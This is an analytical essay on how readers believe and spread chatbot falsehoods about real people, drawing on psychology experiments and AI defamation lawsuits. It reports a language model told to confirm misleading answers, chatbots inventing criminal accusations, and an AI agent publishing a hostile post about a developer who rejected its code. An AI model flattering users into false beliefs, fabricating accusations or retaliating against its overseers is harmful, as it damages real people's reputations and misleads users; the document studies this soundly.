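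People can come to believe a wrong answer even about something they saw themselves. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then divided them into four groups (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024). One group had no interview. The other three answered 25 questions about the video, five of them misleading. One of these groups got the questions in a written survey, another from a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third from a chatbot that ran on a language model.

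One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. If a participant said there was a camera, the language model confirmed the answer, praised the participant's attention to detail and added that the camera had probably captured the car. The researchers had instructed the model to agree with people and reinforce their answers.

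Everyone then answered questions about what they remembered, and did so again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people remembered as true:

| | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 11% | 20% |
| Written survey | 22% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 27% | 28% |
| Language model | 36% | 37% |

People who talked to the language model accepted an average of 1.8 of the five details, so the 36 percent figure is the share of details accepted. The abstract and the results section differ on whether it refers to responses or to users.

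Part of this effect comes from the misleading questions rather than AI. Asked on paper, they doubled the share of false memories, from 11 to 22 percent. The scripted chatbot added five points, which could be chance, and the language model's confirmations added roughly another ten. After a week, the gap between people who had talked to the language model and people who had no interview had narrowed from about 26 points to 16, because those without an interview had developed more false memories. But those who had talked to the language model were still more confident in theirs.

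The false details came from the questions, and the language model's replies reinforced them. Something similar could happen when a user asks a chatbot which client the accountant defrauded. The question presupposes fraud, and a model that tends to agree with its users might name a client. A test that asks only neutral questions, such as "Who is she?", would miss these errors, which may be among the most believable because the user already half believes them.

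This may happen at a different rate with ordinary chatbots. Their developers don't usually instruct them to confirm whatever a witness reports, and many would correct a false assumption at least some of the time. The experiment also concerned details of an event, not the reputation of a named person. None of its misleading questions would have led someone who believed them to suspect a person who wasn't there.

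### Named but invented people

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested beliefs about named people, though the people were fictional and the false statements were made in videos instead of text. In their first two experiments, participants watched John Carter, a local official, apparently admit he had taken a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 for "impossible to say".

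In the second experiment, with 275 participants, people who saw the fake confession without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those who saw a version with background noise covering the incriminating words gave an average of −0.29. A warning beforehand that the video was a deepfake lowered the average to 0.62, removing about 63 percent of the confession's effect. In a third experiment, participants watched Amelia Palmer, a vegan influencer, confess that someone had seen her eating meat. Those who knew from a warning that the video was fake still gave an average rating of 1.04 when asked whether it had happened.

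Even people who believed the warning and knew the video was fake often relied on its content. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a similar result for fake videos of a witness accusing someone. A warning made the video seem less reliable but only partly reduced ratings of guilt, and undermining the witness's credibility didn't make the warning more effective.

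A tester who wants to know how much a false statement harms the accountant should ask readers what they think of her, as well as whether they believe the statement. Readers might be fairly sure that a chatbot invented her conviction and still think something must be wrong.

A general reminder that deepfakes exist worked almost as well for John Carter as the specific warning, with an average guilt rating of 0.73. This is surprising given the poor results for chatbot disclaimers, but people may take more notice of a warning just before a single video than of one they see every day. The reminder made participants no more likely to think that the video was fake, so it must have lowered the guilt ratings in some other way. Each group had only about 40 people, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that a fictional story can affect how people interpret such questions. Participants may have assumed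 that in a story about a bribe, the bribe really happened.

None of these experiments measured whether readers believe a chatbot's false claims about a named, real person. The results about how a model presents its answers are the most likely to carry over, because tone, confidence and explanations don't depend on the subject. If models differ noticeably in these ways, that would be a good reason for a test to measure belief separately for each model.

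There is much less reason to weight different kinds of claim differently. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the category of content, for example by comparing answers about a high-stakes subject with answers about a harmless one. Readers seem likely to doubt an invented poisoning more quickly than an invented reprimand for late paperwork, but these experiments haven't shown that they do, so for now a tester who assigned the two claims belief rates of 5 and 60 percent would be guessing.

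Belief may also depend on who the statement is about. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen, in which people followed an algorithm more when it predicted a high risk of reoffending for black defendants or a low risk for white ones. If readers treat chatbots the same way, more of them will believe an invented conviction when it is about some people than when it is about others. A belief rate averaged over all the people named in a test would hide this difference, just as an average error rate can hide how badly models do on obscure academics.

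## How false statements are repeated by people and by machines

An employer who believes that the accountant has a fraud conviction may mention it to a colleague, who may then believe it too. If the colleague has already seen the claim in a chatbot's answer, hearing it again may make it more convincing. Repetition belongs in a score only if it adds a good deal of harm, and if it adds more harm for some models' false statements than for others'.

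### Why repeated statements seem truer

The illusory truth effect goes back to an experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. They gave people 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sport and the arts, few of which students would have known to be true or false. In three sessions, two weeks apart, people rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. They came to rate the statements repeated in every session as more likely to be true, whether those statements were true or false. Ratings of the other statements did not change.

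The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to take in, and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. A newer theory is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, such as an accountant's name and the word "fraud", so the statement seems to fit what a person already knows.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in total. On average, repetition raised ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which Ye and colleagues call a small effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of a repeated statement is higher than about 64 percent of the ratings of new ones. The estimate includes a correction for signs that small studies with weak results are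 missing from the literature. This correction seems wise, since an earlier review found that 96 percent of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results.

*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* points out that most of this research uses trivia. News headlines are closer to false statements about people, and the effect for them was only 0.17 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34).

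The belief rate *b* is a share of readers, so these figures need converting. Suppose that readers' degrees of belief follow a bell curve, and that a reader counts as a believer above some threshold. Meeting the claim once more would then raise *b* roughly as follows:

| *b* for a new claim | *b* after repetition, using the effect for headlines | *b* after repetition, using the average effect |
|---|---|---|
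| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 36% | 44% |
| 50% | 57% | 64% |

The effect for headlines would raise a belief rate of 35 percent to about 41 percent. In Yazan and colleagues' trivia experiment, a warm tone raised acceptance of wrong answers much more, from 35 to 53 percent.

In Hassan and Barber (2021), *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, people saw some trivia statements as many as 27 times, and rated statements truer the more often they had seen them. The effect also lasts. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people at intervals of up to a month and still found it after a month. The repetition probably doesn't have to be exact, because Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between repeating a statement word for word and repeating its gist. This matters for rumours, since people who pass on a chatbot's claim will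 rarely quote it exactly.

### False headlines and absurd claims

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, showed 949 people 12 headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half of them false, and asked whether they would consider sharing each one. After some unrelated questions, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 12 new ones, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). False headlines averaged 1.65 if they were new and 1.77 if people had seen them once before.

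The researchers also counted the people whose average rating for the false headlines was above the middle of the scale. There were 38 (about 4 percent) for new headlines and 73 (about 8 percent) for repeated ones. A single earlier exposure nearly doubled the number, though more than nine in ten people still gave the repeated headlines an average rating at or below the middle.

Half of the participants first saw the false headlines with a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. They gave false headlines slightly lower ratings, but still rated repeated ones as more accurate than new ones. The effect also held for headlines that went against a person's politics.

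Repetition seems to do little to make absurd claims more believable. In another of Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, it raised ratings of false trivia, such as the claim that Angel Falls is in Brazil, from 3.39 to 3.77 on a six-point scale. It did not significantly change ratings of statements like "The earth is a perfect square", which stayed at about 1.1.

A more sensitive test did find that repetition made absurd statements seem slightly truer on average. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, showed 232 people absurd statements, such as the claim that elephants run faster than cheetahs, five times each. On a scale from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true), the repeated statements averaged −41.2 and similar new ones −43.6. Only 53 percent of the participants rated the repeated statements truer than the new ones, and 28 percent rated them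 less true.

A claim that the accountant poisoned three colleagues is much more plausible than a claim that the Earth is square, so repetition could make it somewhat more believable. But if only 2 percent of readers believe it at first, seeing it once more will convince very few of the others.

### When readers stop to judge

Repeating a claim raises belief in it much less if people judged whether it was true when they first saw or heard it. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the effect of repetition was 0.47 when people had only read or heard the statements, 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task with them, and 0.10 when they had judged the statements' truth. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports the same pattern for headlines. People who had first rated the headlines for interest later thought them more accurate than new ones, but people who had first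 rated them for truthfulness did not.

An employer who asks a chatbot about the accountant before hiring her has a reason to consider whether the answer is true. Someone who sees the same claim in an AI summary while looking for her phone number has less reason to. If the results for trivia and headlines also apply to claims like this one, repetition would affect the second reader more.

When people first saw a statement with some indication that it was false, the average effect of repetition reversed, to −0.18, meaning they rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Explicit feedback and information that a source was unreliable had strong effects, while simple labels had no reliable effect, though each of these comparisons rests on few results.

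A change in belief also may not change what people do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw invented anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who saw them once (2.56 against 2.18), but the two groups' intentions to get vaccinated did not differ. However, many people already had firm opinions about vaccines, and an employer choosing between two applicants they don't know may be easier to sway.

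Very little of this gives testers a reason to treat one model's false statements differently from another's. The effect is about the same size for true and false statements, so it seems to depend more on how often people encounter a claim than on whether it is accurate.

Models could still differ in how consistent their errors are. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates of birth for Adam Kalai in three attempts, so a user who asked again would have had good reason to doubt the answer. A model that gives the same wrong date every time repeats the error to anyone who asks twice, and gives different users the same false claim to pass on. Testers can measure this consistency by asking a model the same question many times, without recruiting readers.

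### How far falsehoods travelled on Twitter

The best-known study of how falsehoods spread is Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), *The spread of true and false news online*. It covers about 126,000 *cascades* on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, each consisting of an original tweet and all its retweets. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the stories in these tweets. About 3 million people posted or retweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times.

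Users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, after the researchers allowed for differences between the original posters, such as follower count and activity. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, but the largest 1 percent of retweet chains for false stories routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false stories equally, so the researchers concluded that people were responsible for the difference.

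They think novelty is part of the reason. False stories were less similar than true ones to the tweets users had seen in the previous 60 days, and their replies expressed more surprise and disgust. If surprising claims about private people also spread further, *r* will be higher for an invented fraud conviction than for a wrong graduation year. A severity score already gives the conviction more weight. But people may be slower to believe a surprising claim, in which case a higher *r* would go with a lower *b*.

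Vosoughi and colleagues compared false stories with true ones, but a test of AI models has to compare false statements with each other. Even if all falsehoods spread 70 percent more readily than truths, that would not be a reason to rank one model's errors as worse than another's.

The sample also leaves out falsehoods that no fact-checker investigated, and these probably include nearly all false statements about accountants. Politics was the largest category in the study. Retweets, like views, are not a sign that people believed what they read.

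### What people say they would share

Vosoughi and colleagues observed what people shared. In experiments, researchers more often ask people what they would share, which is easier but less reliable.

Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Participants judged the human-written statements accurate 49.6 percent of the time and the AI-written ones 36.3 percent of the time. But they were about equally willing to share both kinds, at 11.6 percent of the human-written statements and 11.9 percent of the AI-written ones.

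A gap of 13 percentage points in belief had no visible effect on sharing. Across all the answers, the correlation between how accurate people thought a statement was and whether they would share it was only 0.162. A tester therefore can't assume that a more believable error will also spread further. The reliance-weighted score has a related problem, because it is based on the assumption that only believers pass a claim on. If people who doubt a claim also share it, the score leaves out everyone they convince.

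These results may not apply to a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. The researchers asked GPT-4 for an incorrect statement about COVID-19, and it produced single sentences, such as a claim that the virus spreads only in cold weather. Participants rated the accuracy of each statement and said whether they would share it, and thinking about accuracy can change what people choose to share.

Sharing rates also depend on how researchers ask the question and count the answers. Pennycook and colleagues' participants said they would consider sharing 35 percent of the false headlines that had no warning, counting "maybe" as a yes. Bashardoust and colleagues left out people who answered "don't know". The two experiments also used different material, so the gap between 35 and 12 percent has several possible causes, and a tester who needed one number would have no good way to choose between the two figures.

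In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false. They asked one group whether they believed each headline and another whether they would share it, so that the question about belief would not influence decisions about sharing. Within each group, some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose to see them, some saw fact-checks by people, and some saw none.

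ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. It labelled only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. When it called a true headline false, people's belief in the headline fell by 13 percentage points, but there was no clear effect on their willingness to share it. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points and willingness to share rose by 10.

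In its unsure answers, ChatGPT often said that something was possible but that it had no information about whether it had happened. A chatbot might answer similarly if someone asks whether the accountant has a conviction. This result suggests that such an answer could make the accusation more believable and more likely to spread, even if the chatbot did not invent it. However, the result comes from only two headlines, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, and the effect on sharing was barely significant.

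People who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were also 29 to 39 percentage points more willing to share the headlines, whatever the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues point out that this does not show the fact-checks caused the difference. People may have chosen to see fact-checks of headlines they already wanted to share.

Repetition can also make people more comfortable sharing something they don't believe. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review of the psychology of misinformation, describes an experiment by Effron and Raj in which people saw headlines up to four times. Repetition made them feel it was less wrong to share a headline labelled as false, even if they did not believe it. The employer's colleague might likewise repeat the story about the accountant because everyone in the office has already heard it.

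### After a correction

Someone may eventually tell the employer that the accountant has no conviction, but that may not undo the damage. People sometimes go on believing a false claim after they learn it has been corrected, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*, so a tester has reason to count even the readers whom corrections reach. The same review cites work by Swire and colleagues, who found that familiarity from repeated exposure contributes to the effect.

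However, in Ye and colleagues' analysis, people who learned after a delay that statements were false later rated them much less true than new statements, by 1.12 standard deviations. This average comes from only seven results, but it suggests that people can remember that a claim was false, at least in an experiment.

Correcting a false statement may not repair a person's reputation as easily as it corrects a belief about trivia. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, warning people that the video of John Carter's confession was fake removed only part of its effect, even though they were warned before they watched it. An employer who learns the truth about the accountant weeks later has had time to form a bad opinion of her, and may not fully revise it.

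Krueger and Osler make a similar point with an imaginary example. A chatbot invents an affair between two film stars, and directors remain reluctant to hire them even after everyone has learned that it was false. This is plausible, but to decide how much weight to give corrected accusations, a tester would need to know how much of the harm remains, and neither the example nor the experiments with trivia can show that.

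### Do chatbots gossip?

Machines may repeat false statements too, if one model's output reaches another through training or web search. Krueger and Osler call this "bot-to-bot gossip".

Krueger and Osler's definition of gossip requires a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject. Gossip must also go beyond common knowledge, and it usually suggests that the subject has broken a moral, legal or social rule. ChatGPT's false accusation against Jonathan Turley fits this definition but a wrong graduation year does not, so the definition covers roughly the same statements that a severity score would emphasise. Krueger and Osler argue that a chatbot's friendly, personal style can make users feel that someone is confiding in them, and so make the gossip easier to trust, though they do not think that chatbots are conscious or enjoy gossip.

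Their main evidence is the case of Kevin Roose, the reporter who wrote about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft severely restricted it after his article went viral. When people later asked other chatbots how they felt about Roose, one answer from Google's Gemini criticised his "focus on sensationalism", and one from Llama 3 accused him of manipulating Sydney with flattery, sympathy and threats.

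The screenshots Roose received show that several models from different companies produced hostile text about him. They don't show how often this happened, because friends and readers had more reason to send him a hostile answer than a dull one. The question also invited an opinion, so it may have drawn criticism that a request for a biography would not have.

The idea that the models learned their hostility from online discussions of Roose's article is an inference. Even if they did, people presumably wrote most of those discussions, so the models would have learned it from people rather than from other models.

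Krueger and Osler reply that, as far as they know, no person had accused Roose of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney, so the accusations must have come from the chatbots. It is hard to be sure that no one had, because so many people discussed the article. Even if no one had, each model could have produced the criticism from the same published accounts of the conversation, without learning it from another model.

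Better evidence would be a distinctive false detail that originated in one model's output and later appeared in another's without a web search. Turley's supposed trip to Alaska is distinctive enough, but he wrote about the accusation in *USA Today*, so a later model could have learned of it from his article. Researchers would need a detail that had appeared online only as a model's output.

Krueger and Osler call gossip between machines "feral" because a story that doesn't have to stay believable could grow wilder each time it is repeated. But growing wilder might make the story less dangerous. It can damage someone's reputation only when a human reads it, and fewer readers will believe a wilder story. A dull, plausible error that passes unchanged from model to model could do more damage.

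They also warn that people could plant gossip for machines to spread. Their example is a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC that up to 1,000 suspected bots amplified misleading social media posts about Sikhs in Canada. That differs from a chatbot answering a question with a planted claim.

If models do repeat one another, *r* would not include that repetition, because a model can repeat a claim that nobody has yet believed. A tester would have to count everyone who reads the second model's answer as an additional first reader. Those readers might also believe the claim more often, because someone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's could mistake a copied error for independent confirmation.

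### An AI agent's attack on a software developer

A case from February 2026 shows more clearly how a machine's text about a private person can spread. *The bot that bit back* (2026), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes the case. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to the project, and Shambaugh rejected it under a new rule that a human must take responsibility for each contribution.

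The agent then published a blog post that used public information about him, including his past contributions to the project, to present him as an insecure man protecting his influence out of ego and fear of competition. Search engines indexed the post, and journalists wrote about it in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

Here the machine published its claims itself, without a reader passing them on. But the case is weak evidence about false beliefs. Much of the post concerned Shambaugh's motives, which are harder to check than a criminal conviction. Many people also learned of it from articles about an AI agent attacking a developer, so they saw the accusation along with a strong reason to doubt it. A tester who counted articles or views would find that the accusation had spread very widely, though few people may have come to think worse of him.

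The accountant would probably get neither the publicity nor the defence. If an agent wrote a similar post about her, few people might read it, but an employer who searched for her name could find it among the first results.

HIIG also raises the possibility that other AI systems could reuse the post. It argues that text without a human author can seem more objective and therefore more credible, but the evidence for this is mixed at best. Bashardoust and colleagues found that people believed AI-written falsehoods less than human-written ones, even though they did not know which were which. They also cite an experiment in which people rated headlines as less accurate when told that an AI had written them.

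### Is there a value for *r*?

None of these studies supports a numerical value for *r*. The Twitter study comes closest, because its totals allow a rough calculation. About 126,000 original tweets led to a total of more than 4.5 million tweets and retweets, so each tweet or retweet led directly to about 0.972 retweets on average. If that were *r*, there would be about 36 believers for every first believer, including the first.

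But the figure combines true and false stories, depends heavily on a few very large cascades, and counts people who retweeted a story instead of people who believed it. Small changes in *r* also have a large effect on the total when *r* is close to 1. If *r* were 0.9 instead of 0.972, the total would fall from 36 believers to 10.

Experiments on sharing don't measure how many people would see the claim. Suppose 12 percent of believers pass a claim on, roughly the rate at which Bashardoust and colleagues' participants said they would share, and 30 percent of the people who hear it believe it. If each person who shares it tells one colleague, *r* is 0.12 × 1 × 0.3, or 0.036, and repetition adds about 4 percent to the number of believers. If each posts it where 50 people will see it, *r* is 1.8, and the formula no longer gives a finite answer.

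The difference in this example comes entirely from audience size, which depends much more on the person who repeats the claim than on the model that produced it. A tester who gave one model an *r* of 0.2 and another an *r* of 0.5 would need evidence that people repeat the second model's false statements more often or more persuasively, and these studies don't provide it.

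## What court cases and complaints show about belief, repetition and harm

Lawsuits give some evidence of what experiments can't show, such as what happens when a real employer reads a false accusation against an accountant. People who sue usually have to say who read the statement and how it harmed them, but most of what they say is still unproven. In the American cases described here, only one judge has ruled on the evidence, and she ruled for the AI company.

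### One reader who didn't believe it

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The answer named Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling from the foundation. ChatGPT invented more details when Riehl asked follow-up questions, according to *Client Alert* (2026), an overview of AI defamation cases by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel.

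Riehl had good reasons to doubt the accusation. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. He knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up, and he had a copy of the real complaint. Within about 90 minutes he worked out that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled against him on three separate grounds, according to Inforrm, a media law blog. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no damages to recover, having testified that he suffered none.

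An error count would record one false statement about Walters, a severity score would put it near the top of the scale, and a score based on what Riehl believed would be zero. The judgment gives only limited support to the belief-based score, because only the first ground is about how readers understand a statement. Even if Riehl had believed every word, the judge could still have ruled for OpenAI because the company was not at fault.

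The first ground also combines two ideas. One is that Riehl himself did not believe the output, which was enough to prevent it from having a defamatory meaning, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. The other is that a reasonable user with his experience would not have believed it "without attempting to verify it". This second idea sets a standard for how readers should behave, and many don't meet it. Nearly a third of the people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never opened an ordinary web page to check an answer, and general disclaimers usually do little to help. So a judge could correctly decide that no reasonable reader would believe a statement, even if a third of actual readers would.

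### Readers who allegedly acted on an answer

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. It alleges that an AI Overview contained a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices, that the cited sources did not support the statement, and that customers then cancelled contracts. The statement was about a company rather than a person, but an accountant with her own firm could easily lose clients in the same way.

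If the allegations are true, the company lost a contract each time a customer read the claim and cancelled, even if that customer never repeated it. Like the cautious employer, some customers may have acted on the claim without fully believing it.

Quinn Emanuel reports that the cancelled contracts were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the company claims between $110 million and $210 million, more than 100 times the documented loss. The company may have lost other customers who saw the answer and never called, but nobody can count them directly. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a collection of posts by the law professor Eugene Volokh and others, records that a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed a deadline. No court has yet decided whether the AI Overview caused the cancellations.

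In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that falsely linked him to criminal offences. He alleges that it led to a cancelled concert, according to Search Engine Journal, which also reports that the false summary no longer appears. The concert's organiser, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, apologised to him after learning of the mistake. This is one of the clearest examples of a reader believing a false statement and acting on it, and a single reader was enough because that reader controlled the booking.

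### A dealership's screenshot

Robby Starbuck, an American who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says he found out in August 2024, when a Harley-Davidson dealership in Vermont posted a screenshot of the claim on X. He was campaigning against Harley-Davidson at the time.

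Here the dealership did repeat a model's false statement in public, but it had an obvious motive to do so whether or not it believed the claim. If it doubted the claim, the reliance-weighted score would leave out everyone its post convinced. The post's audience also depended mostly on who followed the dealership and how many people were already arguing about Starbuck.

Starbuck alleged that he repeatedly notified Meta and that it failed to correct the claims, which also included an accusation of Holocaust denial. He and Meta settled the case in August 2025, so no court examined whether people who saw the screenshot believed it. Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

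### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, and in July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025. They include claims that multiple women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of them are true. But at this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Adams has not found that Google defamed him.

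Starbuck's evidence about readers is thin. He says the statements reached his children and colleagues, and Quinn Emanuel adds that a mothers' group allegedly relied on the AI's claims when deciding whether to support his business plans. He also describes two people who approached him in 2025. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Volokh's blog, one of them, a woman, asked if she could pose an "embarrassing question", then asked whether the assault allegations were real. The other person "expressed belief" that Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot.

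The more shocking claim led to a question, and the one that better fitted his politics led to belief. We would expect this if readers are slower to believe serious accusations, but two unnamed people in an unproven complaint are very weak evidence of that.

The woman is also hard to classify. A belief rate would probably count her as not believing the claim, but she took it seriously enough to ask a stranger about it. Adams noted that both people had sought his confirmation, which suggests they had not dismissed the claims outright. Asking him was also the most useful thing she could have done. An employer who asked the accountant about her supposed conviction, instead of quietly hiring somebody else, would give her a chance to deny it.

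The largest number in the case, 2,843,917, is supposedly how many users received false statements about Starbuck, and it came from Google's own chatbot. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system he accuses of constantly misrepresenting the truth about him. Adams replied that the figure only had to be possible at this stage, not probable. A tester should ignore it, because a chatbot normally has no access to records of what it has told other users and can easily invent a precise number. Google may have to hand over better records later in the case, which could show how many people received each statement, but not how many believed it.

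Four of the 22 statements place Starbuck at the Capitol riot, the same false claim that Meta's chatbot had produced a year earlier. This could be the machine gossip that Krueger and Osler worry about, but as with Kevin Roose, there are other explanations. Google's tools could have picked up the claim from news reports about the Meta lawsuit, which repeated it, or both companies' models could have produced it separately based on his politics.

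### Errors that continued after a complaint

James Keene went to prison, then helped the FBI, and an Apple TV series later dramatised his story. He says he complained to Google in May 2025 about AI Overviews that described him as a murderer serving a life sentence, and that Google privately apologised. In October 2026 he amended his complaint to add newer statements, which Bot Mutiny lists. In June 2026 an AI Overview allegedly still said he was serving a life sentence. Others allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. He says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin.

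An error count would weigh these errors equally, although the later ones were much less damaging, since being called a gun dealer is not as bad as being called a murderer of three women. The later errors are probably more believable, though. Anyone can check that Keene is not in prison, but a reader who learns that he did serve a sentence would have little reason to doubt an extra detail about guns.

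Keene names people who he says saw the same or similar results. He also says the statements were "accessible to tens of millions of users daily", which describes the size of Google's audience rather than the number of people who searched for him. The amount he seeks in damages is unclear, because the amended complaint gives $2.5 million in one place and what looks like $250 million in another. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of the case to proceed. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

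Two lawsuits by Sergii Grybniak, against Google and X, involve an even smaller departure from the truth. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had sold them without the required registration but made no finding of fraud, and he settled without admitting any. Grok's answer attributed the claim that he had committed fraud to both the SEC and a federal court ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) notes that this seems to be true of the SEC but not of the court.

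Most readers would easily believe this error, but it may change their opinion of him less than an invented accusation would. Suppose 50 percent of readers would refuse to do business with him after reading an accurate account, and 60 percent would refuse after reading the false one. The error accounts for only 10 of those 60 percentage points, even if every reader believes it. To measure damage to a reputation, a tester needs to compare readers of the false statement with readers of a true one. Otherwise the tester would blame the model for harm that the truth would have done anyway.

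### Does anyone have to believe a libel?

Different legal systems, and different parts of the same system, give different answers. The table compares four sets of rules.

| | Must someone other than the subject read it? | Must someone believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, as the judge applied its law in *Walters* | Yes | Yes |
| Delaware | Yes | No |
| England and Wales | Yes | Usually, in practice |
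| Duty of accuracy in European data protection law | No | No |

The first column concerns *publication*, which in defamation law means communicating a statement to at least one person besides its subject. If a court treats the AI company as the speaker, one answer to one user can count as publication.

Adams explained that a plaintiff in Delaware has to prove that a reader would understand the statement was defamatory, but not that a reader believed it. Someone can understand that "she was convicted of fraud" is a damaging thing to say about an accountant and still think it is false. Adams also distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia judge had decided that case after both sides presented evidence, including evidence about the warnings Riehl saw.

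AI companies often argue that their disclaimers protect them. Mealey's *Google* (2026), a legal news report, says that in January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts, because of the disclaimers. In effect, Google claimed a belief rate of about zero. That is hard to reconcile with experiments in which disclaimers had little effect, or with Google placing these answers at the top of its search results.

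A court in Munich has rejected a similar defence. Two local publishing companies complained about an AI Overview that appeared when users searched for their names with the word "scam". According to UTS (2026), an Australian university, the overview linked them to subscription traps and cited a law firm's warning notice that was about another company. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court treated the summary as Google's own statement and found the disclaimer insufficient. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, though the order is temporary and Google plans to appeal.

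Someone who searches for a company's name plus "scam" already suspects something, or is checking before buying, and would probably be quicker than most people to believe the answer. A test that used only the companies' names could miss both the error and the readers most likely to act on it.

Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk that it is wrong. For example, an employer who doubts a damaging statement about an accountant may still pass over the accountant just to be safe.

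American law also has something close to severity weighting. Under *defamation per se*, which Delaware recognises, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove financial loss if the statement falls into one of a few especially damaging categories, such as an accusation of a serious crime. Courts presume harm from the content of such a statement. Tennessee courts do not, and Google argued that Tennessee law should apply to Starbuck's claim. Adams found that the claim could go ahead under either state's law, because Starbuck had alleged emotional distress, including fear that someone might attack him or his family. He could have that fear because other people might believe the statements, even without knowing whether anyone did.

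Public figures in the United States must also prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That is difficult when nobody at the company knew what the model would write. This requirement is also why Starbuck and Keene emphasise that they complained to Google first. Legal fault thus depends partly on what a company knew, though the statement would do the person the same damage either way.

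### Serious harm in England and Wales

Under the old English test, a statement was defamatory if it tended to damage a person's reputation. Since the Defamation Act 2013, it must also have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to that reputation. A business must show actual or likely serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that judges must consider a statement's actual effect on its readers as well as the meaning of its words.

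This is closer to a reliance-weighted score than any other legal test here. In *Lachaux*, the court considered how serious the allegations were, how many people had probably read them, and whether those readers knew the claimant or might come to know him. These correspond roughly to severity (*s*), the number of first readers (*n*), and the extra weight that a reader with power over the subject might deserve. But the judges inferred the harm from the circumstances, without surveying readers to estimate belief or needing witnesses to testify that they thought worse of him.

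English courts can also take repetition into account. In *Cairns v Modi* (2012), a cricketer sued over a tweet accusing him of match-fixing, which only about 65 people were thought to have read directly. He won £90,000. The Court of Appeal upheld the award and noted how easily such allegations spread online, though it did not estimate how far this one had spread. A tester who counted only the direct readers would have badly underestimated the damage as the judges saw it.

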